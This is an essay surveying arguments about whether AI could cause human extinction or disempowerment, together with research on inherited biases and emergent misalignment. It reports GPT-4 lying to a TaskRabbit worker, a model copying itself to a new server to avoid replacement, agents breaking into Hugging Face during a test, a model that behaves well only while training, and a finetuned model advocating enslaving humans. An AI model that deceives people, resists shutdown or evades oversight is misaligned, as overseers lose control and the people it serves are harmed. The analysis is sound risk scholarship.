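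Amber Dawn, a writer without a technical background, makes the main objection clearly in *Where I'm at with AI risk* (2023). She accepts that a very intelligent AI could have a stupid goal, but she would expect an AI trained on vast amounts of human data to have goals like ours, which are fuzzy and complicated and come with constraints such as not murdering anyone. She also notes that when real systems have gone wrong, they have stayed fairly close to what their developers intended. For example, an AI that was supposed to race a boat round a course learned to go round in circles hitting targets instead. Killing all humans may help with most goals, but not with any goal that includes keeping them alive.

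Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments that the training data also contains facts about clouds, and nobody expects a cloud-like AI as a result. He granted that having more human material makes human-related goals more likely than cloud-related ones, but said the resemblances could be bad. He thought constraint was especially hard to get, because companies are racing to produce impressive results and a system that limits its own power will produce fewer of them. Amber Dawn had also supposed that killing everyone would earn an AI a massive penalty in training, but Bensinger pointed out that nobody would be left to impose it.

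Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, put that last point better. An AI that has learned never to kill everyone will score no higher in training than one that has learned only not to do so during training.

Bensinger's comparison with clouds is less convincing now that developers use post-training to reward models for behaving like considerate assistants, which provides the mechanism Bensinger said was missing. Grunewald's point still holds, because no score can distinguish two rules that produce the same behaviour. Good behaviour therefore can't rule out the dangerous rule, but Grunewald's point gives no reason to think that the AI has learned it.

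Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that an AI's goals could be very human-like and still lead to a bad outcome. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it for ever. They don't consider this plausible, because anyone skilled enough to give an AI all the other values could surely add the last one. The example is meant to show that an AI could be 95% like us and still get rid of something we can't do without.

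### Why they expect extinction and not enslavement

An indifferent AI would have no desire to dominate anyone and, once it had better machines, little use for human labour. Optimists sometimes reply with David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this argument fails when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one. People might be useful to an AI for a while, but MIRI expects it to make itself indispensable, or stay hidden, until it could strike decisively.

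Humans might survive if the AI cared about them very slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that sets aside a billionth of the universe for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, so humanity would end as soon as somebody wished for it to end. It might alter people to suit itself and preserve them in that form, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. Some of these futures would count as disempowerment, and a few come close to enslavement. Yudkowsky and Soares use them to illustrate how many ways an AI could care about people wrongly. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

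### Would a takeover kill most people?

Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Soares that a takeover by misaligned AI would be a disaster, but disagrees that it would almost certainly kill us all. Much of their dispute developed in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where another AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, first objected that Soares hadn't asked how much an AI would have to give up to spare us.

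Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Most of this gain would come from expanding sooner, since keeping Earth liveable might delay the AI by about a month. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed humans. Humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on many things it barely cares about. Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at around 50%. He was more worried about war than indifference, because AI systems fighting one another might be unable to risk even a few days' delay.

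Greenblatt estimated in a comment that if misaligned AI took over, there was a 50% chance it would kill more than 99% of people, and that in two-thirds of those cases it would kill everyone, which makes the chance of extinction about 33%. He later edited the comment to say that both outcomes now seemed notably less likely, with perhaps a 20% chance of more than 99% of people dying. Elsewhere he has put extinction at roughly 25%, with about half of all living people dying on average. He thinks an AI might keep us alive because it cared slightly, or because others who cared, such as aliens, would pay it to. He describes these estimates as rough, and nobody has any data that could make them precise.

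Soares replied to Christiano that an AI with a slight fondness for something like humans would probably build an improved replica and not keep the originals. He also didn't expect long wars between AI systems. But he conceded that his post only explained what an AI would do if it were completely indifferent, and that he couldn't confidently rule out a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He hadn't thought much about that possibility because he considers losing the rest of the universe far more important. Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. That seems right, and it matters to anyone who takes "everyone dies" literally.

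In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky responds to the argument that an AI would spare us because that would take so little of its resources. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun and left a gap for us would lose that share of its energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. It's a good reply to anyone who assumes that an AI would give something up just because it's a tiny share of what it has. But a billionaire who turns down a stranger may still spend thousands on a cause he cares about only slightly. Whether the AI would leave us the sunlight therefore depends on whether it cares about us at all, which brings back the question of how human-like its goals would be.

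The disagreement greatly affects estimates of extinction risk. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI takeover at 20%. One thinks a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, which makes her overall estimate of extinction 5%. The other puts that chance at 95%, so his overall estimate is 19%.

### A warning with a condition

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they mean their book's title as a warning, not as a statement of complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison to his lips but can still put it down.

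MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide until someone knows how to align it. As a first step, it calls for an "off switch", which means identifying the developers, tracking the hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored places, so that governments could shut it down if they decided to. MIRI doesn't think a well-funded crash programme of safety research would be enough. It can imagine the work taking several generations of researchers, and thinks it extremely unlikely that the world has that long.

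This view is extremely pessimistic, but it isn't fatalistic. MIRI's figure of more than 90% applies to a world without an aggressive policy response, and MIRI says that such a response could avert the catastrophe. People who cite the figure as proof that we are doomed whatever we do leave out that condition. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't want to ban superintelligence forever. Mindplex's hostile review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, quotes their footnote that life from Earth, including superhuman AI, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder".

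### The two arguments don't add up

The two pessimist arguments contradict each other about what AI will be like. In the inherited-flaws argument, AI is dangerous because its motives come from us, whereas in the indifference argument it is dangerous because they don't. At most one of these can be the main explanation for any one AI, so the arguments don't strengthen each other, though people who find both persuasive may feel that they do.

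To combine them, a forecaster has to divide her probability between the possibilities and then ask how likely doom would be under each:

P(doom) = P(human-like) × P(doom if human-like) + P(alien) × P(doom if alien) + P(neither) × P(doom if neither)

Suppose she gives these numbers. The "Neither" row covers an AI that reliably does what its developers want or has no lasting goals of its own. The small risk there comes from people misusing the AI.

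| What the AI turns out to be like | Probability | Chance of doom if so | Contribution to P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like, with our vices | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Alien and indifferent to us | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Neither | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 47% |

Adding the 40% and the 80% would have given her 120%, which is impossible. She might instead have treated the arguments as two independent dangers, both of which humanity has to survive, making the chance of doom 1 − (0.6 × 0.2) = 88%. That calculation would make sense for a world with one AI of each kind, if the two were independent and neither restrained the other. For a single AI, it counts the same machine twice. Her total can't be higher than 80%, the largest chance in the third column, however she divides her probability between the rows.

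Now suppose new experiments persuade her that AI motives resemble ours more than she thought. She raises "human-like" to 50% and lowers "alien" to 20%. The contributions become 20%, 16% and 3%, and her P(doom) falls from 47% to 39%. Evidence for one pessimist argument has made her more optimistic because it counted against another that she considered deadlier. Someone who feared human vices more than indifference would move the other way. The evidence should also change the kind of doom she expects, since enslavement is easier to explain if the AI is human-like.

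A real AI might not fit into one row, because it could have some drives that look human and others unlike any we know. A careful forecaster would give that possibility its own row. Both arguments also assume that an AI would find resources useful and have reason to avoid being switched off, whether it was greedy like a human or alien and indifferent. If that assumption turned out to be wrong, the chance of doom would fall in both rows.

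## The sceptical argument: the fears describe people, not machines

Many sceptics reject the assumption that a machine would have any reason to avoid being switched off. People want to go on living, and these sceptics think that when a machine talks fluently, people imagine it wants the same. Others point to predicted technological apocalypses that never came, or to the money that AI companies can raise by sounding dangerous. These arguments try to explain why people believe in doom, and the explanations could be correct even if AI were extremely dangerous. To show that the danger is small, a sceptic also has to examine how AI might take control or kill everyone, and a few have done so.

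### Two stories about scheming machines

Yuval Noah Harari has told one of the best-known stories about AI, both on American television and in the New York Times. In his version, OpenAI tested whether its model GPT-4 could solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The model couldn't, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve one. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the captcha. Harari concludes that AI can already manipulate people.

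Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, compares this with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, the group that ran the test. According to Quanta, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They dealt with the worker on its behalf. When GPT-4 lost track of the task, they reminded it that it couldn't solve captchas but the worker could. (Quanta later corrected its account of how the researchers had helped.) OpenAI left the prompts and the help out of GPT-4's system card, which described the model's training and failures. Harari's version closely follows the system card.

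So GPT-4 didn't devise the plan, but it did make up the vision impairment. Quanta's explanation is that the internet is full of accounts of visually impaired people struggling with captchas, which made this excuse statistically likely. That is probably right, but it hardly answers the inherited-flaws argument that models pick up human deceptions from human text. The lie also convinced the man who received it, whether or not there was any intent to deceive him.

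Geoffrey Hinton told the other story in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. Researchers had told a chatbot that they were going to replace it, and then found that it had copied itself to another server. "This thing really doesn't want to be shut down," Hinton said. Quanta checked this against transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. The researchers had instructed the model to promote renewable energy at all costs and added, "Nothing else matters." They then gave it a company email. The email explained that the company was replacing the model because it no longer wanted to promote renewable energy, and also spelled out how the model might copy itself. (Hinton told Quanta that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, so he may have had a different test in mind.)

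These details undermine the claim that a chatbot spontaneously wanted to live. But Quanta goes too far in saying that a human told it to care about being shut down. In the instructions Quanta quotes, the researchers told the chatbot to care about renewable energy. Copying itself was a means to that end, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. The episode is still weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers supplied both the fanatical goal and the method.

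### Does having a task create a will to survive?

When Quanta asked Hinton whether Claude has a survival instinct, he relied on the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on the story. He said a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out for itself that it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answers that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop her. But that person cares about many other things, and one cup isn't worth much trouble. Even so, she will go round a locked door or wait out a power cut if she can. Mitchell's example shows that a task needn't lead to limitless accumulation, but not that a machine would do nothing to protect its ability to finish. MIRI is worried about systems that companies train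 to complete long, difficult jobs despite obstacles. Only experiments can settle how far that training pushes a system towards hoarding resources and preventing people from stopping it.

Mitchell thinks language misleads us. Nobody worries that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will fight to stay switched on until it has finished a video, because Sora doesn't talk to us. The comparison is a good check on our reactions, since a chatty system will seem more alive than a silent one whatever is going on inside. But Sora also has no way to resist being switched off, whereas an AI agent with access to a company's email and servers has some. Mitchell herself says a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only role-playing.

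She also cites the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who suggested that the real thing that pursues a single goal at any cost is a big corporation. On this view people have modelled their imaginary AI on capitalism, which would make even the indifference argument a projection. Corporations are an awkward example for a sceptic, though, because they exist. If a company can do great harm in pursuit of profit without hating anyone, the idea of harmful indifference isn't a fantasy. (A corporation consists of people who have survival instincts, so it isn't a clean precedent for a machine either.)

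Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, has a more fundamental objection. He works in the enactive approach, which traces thinking back to how living things keep themselves alive. A cell constantly rebuilds itself, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It has to let in nutrients without letting in so much that it falls apart. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, and Di Paolo thinks caring about anything begins there. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, because it doesn't fall apart if it says the wrong words.

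Di Paolo doesn't rule out a machine that cares. He imagines a robot whose skills fade when it doesn't use them and whose parts overheat when it does, so it must always balance the two dangers. Such a robot might ask to postpone a task until the next day. He used to ask his students whether they wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars. Quanta concludes that Hinton has things backwards, because survival would have to be the machine's central concern and could never be just a subgoal.

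Di Paolo's argument is about what it takes to care about staying alive, but Hinton's only needs a machine that acts to keep itself running, for whatever reason. Stockfish, the chess program that MIRI uses as its example, has no body or metabolism, yet it defends its king tenaciously because it can't win otherwise. Di Paolo's argument counts against Harari's claim that AI agents have acquired a will to survive, and against the idea of a machine that enjoys ruling people, but much less against the indifference argument.

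Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Mitchell that people wrongly see human feelings in machines. They use the example of an actress who studies drunks without getting drunk to warn against assuming that a model feels what it can imitate. But while Mitchell sees AI as one more powerful technology, they think it could pursue a goal without any of the feelings that hold people back.

### The apocalypses that never came

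In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor lists a century of confident predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation. After the First World War, politicians and writers expected the next war to do it. Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation. People later feared nuclear explosions, lasting radioactive fallout and, in the 1980s, a "nuclear winter" in which soot from burning cities would block the sun. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of exhausted resources and lethal pollution. The next fear was that global warming would make the planet uninhabitable.

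*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, has a similar list and a blunter conclusion. Lewis calls the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence "nonsense with no basis in fact" and asks only why people make it. Landau-Taylor is more careful, saying that each prediction has its own reasoning and that we should judge it on its technical merits.

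A crude calculation shows how much such a list could tell us. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect from the next trial if you begin with no idea how often something succeeds, and have then seen n failures and no successes:

Probability that the next one succeeds = 1 / (n + 2)

Landau-Taylor's list has eight failures, if we count nuclear explosions, fallout and winter separately. That gives AI doom a probability of 10%, close to the figure Evan Hubinger gave. But *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events, most of them religious. With 200 failures, the probability falls to about 0.5%. The formula is too simple for this subject, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on which predictions we treat as comparable.

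Some of the differences make AI doom less likely than the other predicted disasters. Ehrlich predicted famine and Baldwin predicted the ruin of Europe, and killing every human being is much harder than causing either. Other differences make AI doom more likely. For example, a hostile superintelligence, unlike a famine, would look for ways round the measures people take against it.

The lists also count some disasters as false alarms when people may have prevented them. Landau-Taylor says that industry was perfectly able to solve the pollution problem, but he also says that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s. Lewis accepts that nuclear war posed a real existential threat and says that dismantling warheads reduced it. A warning that something will happen unless people act isn't proved wrong if they act and it doesn't happen. The League of Nations and the interwar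 naval treaties, however, didn't stop the Second World War. Bombers flattened cities but civilisation survived, so the danger Baldwin warned of was real, though he exaggerated it.

In 2019 a commentator warned of a coming pandemic that would rapidly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis counts this as a failed panic because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That judgement is very harsh, since a pandemic did come and most people would have been glad of the warning.

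With extinction there is a further problem, which is that nobody could be alive to record a correct forecast. Any list of past predictions of human extinction will contain only failures, whether the people who made them were foolish or humanity was lucky. Suppose one civilisation has a 10% chance of destroying itself each decade and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has about a 35% chance of lasting a century and the second about 99%. But if both do last, their historians will write exactly the same list. (Philosophers disagree about how much the survivors can infer from the fact that they survived.)

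This excuse doesn't cover predictions of famine or collapse, because plenty of people would have survived to confirm them. Everyone could see that Ehrlich's forecast failed. The record therefore gives us reason to distrust people who announce that civilisation is about to end, and particularly the dates they give.

Landau-Taylor's best point is about those dates. He thinks a popular prediction of apocalypse usually starts with a sound argument that something could destroy us in principle. Then somebody vividly describes it happening within a decade or two, using much looser assumptions, and the public remembers the description without the caveats. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligence, had to be given a note explaining that 2027 was only the single most likely year for human-level AI in its authors' view, and that their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032.

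### Who gains from sounding dangerous

A company that says its product could wipe out humanity is also saying that the product is powerful, and investors pay for powerful products. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls this the "human extinction humble brag". He adds that rivals have to make the same claim, because if Sam Altman said that OpenAI's models could end the world and Dario Amodei didn't say the same of Anthropic's, people would conclude that OpenAI had the better models. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also warns readers not to treat the industry as a trustworthy narrator.

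This theory got a boost in September 2026, when Reuters and the Financial Times reported that a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public warned of "existential risks to humanity". The draft also showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, suggests that Anthropic may have been "doom-bragging", distracting investors from its losses, or being prudent. Prudence seems enough to explain the warning. Companies list every serious risk in a prospectus so that shareholders can't sue them later for hiding one, and Amodei had talked about this risk in public for years.

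What the insiders said is harder to explain as marketing. Hubinger posted that AI could kill everyone, and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one (quoted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus, 2026). A company that wanted to boast would say that the technology was dangerous in other people's hands. Jacob Coxon, whom The Washington Times (2026) quotes as insisting "This is not a marketing stunt", said that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. This is only one man's account, but if it is right, the executives are doing the opposite of what a publicity campaign would call for.

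Other people have warned about AI after leaving the industry, or without ever working in it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable protest or departure over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023. MIRI wants governments to ban the product, so its warnings are hard to explain as marketing. These people may have other incentives, but those are different from the ones in the theory about investors. A frightening book can sell well, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks "doomers" may have raised close to a billion dollars in funding.

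A common reply is that insiders who really believed this would stop. TechSpot quotes Coxon's explanation for why they don't. He says many people at OpenAI haven't fully taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but think they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Marcus, who regards the extinction scenarios as absurd, finds their sincerity believable but their justification terrifying.

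Sincere people can still be wrong for reasons connected with money and status. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley spent years cultivating a myth about geniuses who build things the rest of us can't understand, and now seems to believe it. There is also a selection effect, because someone who expects AI to be an ordinary, useful product has less reason to devote a career to preventing it from killing everyone. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, as Hamiel points out, so his agreement with MIRI that the danger is serious isn't independent confirmation.

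Marcus's main complaint is that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, whatever the speakers intended. If he's right, people who fear AI should think much harder about how they warn others, though their warnings could still be true.

### The case on the merits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a full alternative to the pessimists' picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They mean "normal" like electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades and remained under human control. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that this will lead to a sudden loss of control.

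Part of their argument is that AI spreads slowly. Researchers can invent a new method quickly, but companies then have to build useful products with it, and people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people, and with good reason. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

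The more important part is about power. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared sequence as follows:

greater capability → greater power → loss of control

Pessimists such as Yudkowsky assume that a sufficiently capable AI will get power whatever we do, so they think safety depends entirely on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent AI from getting that power by limiting what capable systems can get hold of. They suggest giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it while it works, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock exchange during a crash. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them, or firms that required approval would lose out to competitors that didn't.

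All this works only if people can keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that keeping a true superintelligence in a box would be "a terrifying prospect". They think we won't face it, because in most fields people who use AI will be about as capable as AI on its own. Chess is an exception, where a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's move. The dispute with MIRI is largely about whether hacking, scientific research and military strategy will turn out like chess. (Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission when the subject is human extinction.)

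They also make testable predictions, including that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But an AI might be able to get people's help without that kind of persuasion. The TaskRabbit worker was doing a paid job and, as far as he knew, acting in his own interest.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects nearly all of this view. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress is strictly limited, and that control can work without alignment. One weak point in the case for slow adoption is that Narayanan and Kapoor expect most risks to come from AI in use, not in development. An AI can also do harm before any customer has adopted it, as OpenAI's agents did this year when they broke into the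 AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had disabled safeguards for the test, and that this was the sort of bad engineering they want to prevent.

Their essay describes what they consider the median outcome, and they don't give any probabilities. You could agree that AI will most likely turn out like electricity and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, as Hubinger does. The essay is an excellent reply to someone who says that doom is the most likely result, but it is much less useful for judging how small the risk is.

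Marcus attacks the claim about extinction more directly. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, and even setting aside the option of unplugging them, he says somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every human. He has never seen a sophisticated attempt. He finds that part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak, and thinks that people who predict a war between humans and machines know very little about war. He does worry about cyberattacks and disinformation, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

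Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, did try to work out the details of three possible routes to extinction, using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate, according to the Los Angeles Times column. They found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome major obstacles. Hamiel quotes their conclusion that they couldn't show that AI could definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but "could not rule out the possibility". He complains that nobody ever rules anything out, and he's right that "not ruled out" is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, calls numerical forecasts of extinction "prophecies", because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

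It's reasonable to ask how AI would kill everyone, at least when someone is confident that it will. Pessimists usually answer that you can be sure of losing to Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play. That's a good answer to someone who demands every detail of the plan. But we know from the rules of chess that the game can be won, and how, whereas nobody knows whether an AI could kill eight billion people spread over every continent with the time and equipment it would have. Superior intelligence wouldn't help if physics or logistics made that impossible.

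Marcus's objection is much weaker against disempowerment, which doesn't require the AI to kill everyone or even to fight. Hamiel, who calls the extinction claim preposterous, says his P(doom) would be above zero if the term included disempowerment. Marcus also objects mainly to the timing. His headline says AI won't kill all humans by 2030, and he presumes superintelligence will exist eventually.

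### What a psychological explanation can do

Explaining why someone believes a thing doesn't refute it. A hypochondriac can get cancer. But a good explanation can show that the person's belief isn't evidence, if he would have held it whether or not it was true. Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

Odds of danger after hearing the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

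Suppose you put the danger at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then hear a warning from someone who had a 60% chance of giving it if the danger was real and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The warning was three times as likely if the danger was real, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25%. Then you learn that he is a lifelong alarmist who had a 60% chance of giving the warning either way. Your estimate goes back to 10% but no lower, because a warning that was equally likely either way isn't evidence of safety.

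The sceptical argument works only against testimony. Hubinger's history and employer matter when you decide how far to trust his estimate of "more than 10%". But Erich Grunewald argues that training can't distinguish an AI that will never kill everyone from one that merely won't do it during training. You can check that reasoning yourself, and whether it is good doesn't depend on his state of mind or his investments.

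Showing that someone would hold a belief whatever the facts also requires some evidence. One sign is that the belief never changes. Roger Dearnaley and Ryan Greenblatt have both lowered their estimates, so neither fits the description of someone who would predict doom regardless.

Thelot's essay shows how such explanations can go wrong. Thelot describes the typical stages of a religious apocalypse: a corrupt world receives a prophecy, suffers, comes close to destruction, is saved, and enters a perfect age. Predictions about AI fit this pattern quite well, and Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But the essay's own example of a rescue in a secular story is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would fit several of the same stages,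 and it would be a mistake to treat it mainly as an expression of anxiety.

A LessWrong post, *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, goes further and likens "doomers" to people with mental disorders. It says that fear of a malevolent AI closely mirrors paranoid personality disorder. It associates belief in a godlike AI with schizotypal personality disorder or paranoid schizophrenia, and posing as a prophet with the grandiosity of bipolar mania. It also mentions obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalised anxiety.

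The post's only evidence for these links is resemblance. It cites no study, survey or clinical record of people who fear AI, and doesn't compare them with anyone else. It cites Steven Pinker on our tendency to notice bad news, but that tendency affects everyone, including people who aren't worried about AI. The resemblance is also weak for the best-known pessimists. A paranoid person thinks someone wants to harm him, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have no feelings about us.

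Suppose researchers did find more anxiety among people who expect doom. Those people might be inventing the danger, but they might also be quicker to notice a real one, or be anxious because they think their children are going to die. To discredit the belief, one would have to show that the anxiety came first and would have led to the same conclusion even if AI were safe. The post doesn't try to show this. It does acknowledge that certain dangers from AI deserve serious attention, and some of its advice, such as limiting how much frightening news you read, is sensible whether or not AI is dangerous.

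Pessimists can also use psychology to explain their opponents' views. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true, "myself included". That may well be so, but it doesn't affect how long factories took to benefit from electricity, or whether automatic cut-offs would stop an AI.

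## Do AI systems inherit human flaws, and do the flaws grow?

Researchers have tested several steps of the inherited-flaws argument by training models on flawed material and observing their behavior. They have looked at whether a model acquires the faults of the people it learns from, whether it exaggerates them, whether it can take on a villain's character, and whether it acts like a villain when it gets the chance. No experiment on today's systems can test the last step, in which a superintelligence escapes every check. The nearest substitute is to test whether stronger models behave worse than weaker ones.

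### How a small bias becomes a large one

An experiment with pictures of faces shows that a machine can exaggerate a human bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then used these 5,000 answers to train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

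When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on the correct answers, it classified 96% of new sets correctly and had almost no bias. When they changed 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", it reproduced the 3% bias without enlarging it. But when they trained it on random answers with the same 3% bias, it labelled every set "more sad".

This is the best policy for a program scored on accuracy, even though it looks absurd. Suppose 53% of the answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures helps to predict which ones.

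Always guess "sad": right 53% of the time

Guess "sad" at random 53% of the time: right 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of the time

The program gains almost three percentage points by turning a slight bias into a fixed rule. The participants' real answers lay between the two extremes. The participants were right only 63% of the time, so the program often had little information to use except that bias.

People then picked up the bias from the program. Members of a new group judged sets of faces, saw the program's answer to each set, and could change their own. Before they were shown any of the program's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the end, 61% of their initial answers were "more sad", even though they gave these before seeing the program's answer to that set. In a parallel chain that contained only people, the bias didn't grow.

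This fits the fatalist's view that human flaws get worse as they pass through machines. Accurate data fixed the problem, and the experimenters could easily supply it because they had made the faces themselves by blending sad and happy expressions. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers about how much power a ruler should have. But a chatbot works differently from a classifier. A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so if 53% of its training text is gloomy, about 53% of its output should be too. Exaggeration becomes more likely when post-training rewards one kind of answer over the others.

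### Moral advice from chatbots

Post-training may have had that effect on moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to four language models and to 285 people from a representative American sample. Some were moral choices, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and others set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

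People often judge causing harm more harshly than allowing it, which psychologists call omission bias. Dolan reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025) that AI models showed this bias more strongly than people did. The models recommended inaction even when action might have helped more people. They also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

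The people in the study didn't share the second fault, so it is hard to call it inherited. The models were also more willing than people to donate money or help a competitor, which would be surprising if they had inherited and exaggerated human selfishness.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version with only pretraining didn't show the two biases, and neither did Centaur, which was further trained on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed both strongly. So the biases apparently came from people's ideas of what a good chatbot should say, rather than from the mass of human text. 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that "the preferences and intuitions of laypeople and researchers" can be a bad guide to moral AI. The finding counts against the claim that the training text makes AI flawed, but it supports the fatalist's reply that flawed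 people will correct it.

Reluctance to act also varies greatly between models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports what two OpenAI models advised when asked 1,000 times each about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save five. GPT-4o advised pulling it 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never advised it and o1-mini advised it 40% of the time. Such a large difference between two models from the same company suggests that models don't simply absorb a fixed human flaw from the internet.

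Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers to such dilemmas can change when a researcher labels the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements are unreliable. Cheung and colleagues did vary their wording, but any precise percentage in this field still deserves suspicion.

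### How insecure code produced a villain

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found something much closer to what people fear than a bias towards inaction. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. It also advocated enslaving humans, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues recount in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), although nothing in the coding task mentioned slavery. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Betley, Evans and colleagues published a later version of their work in *Nature* in 2026.

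*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when Betley's team presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the misalignment. When there was no innocent reason for the code, such as teaching, the model seems to have learned to play the kind of person who would slip insecure code to a stranger.

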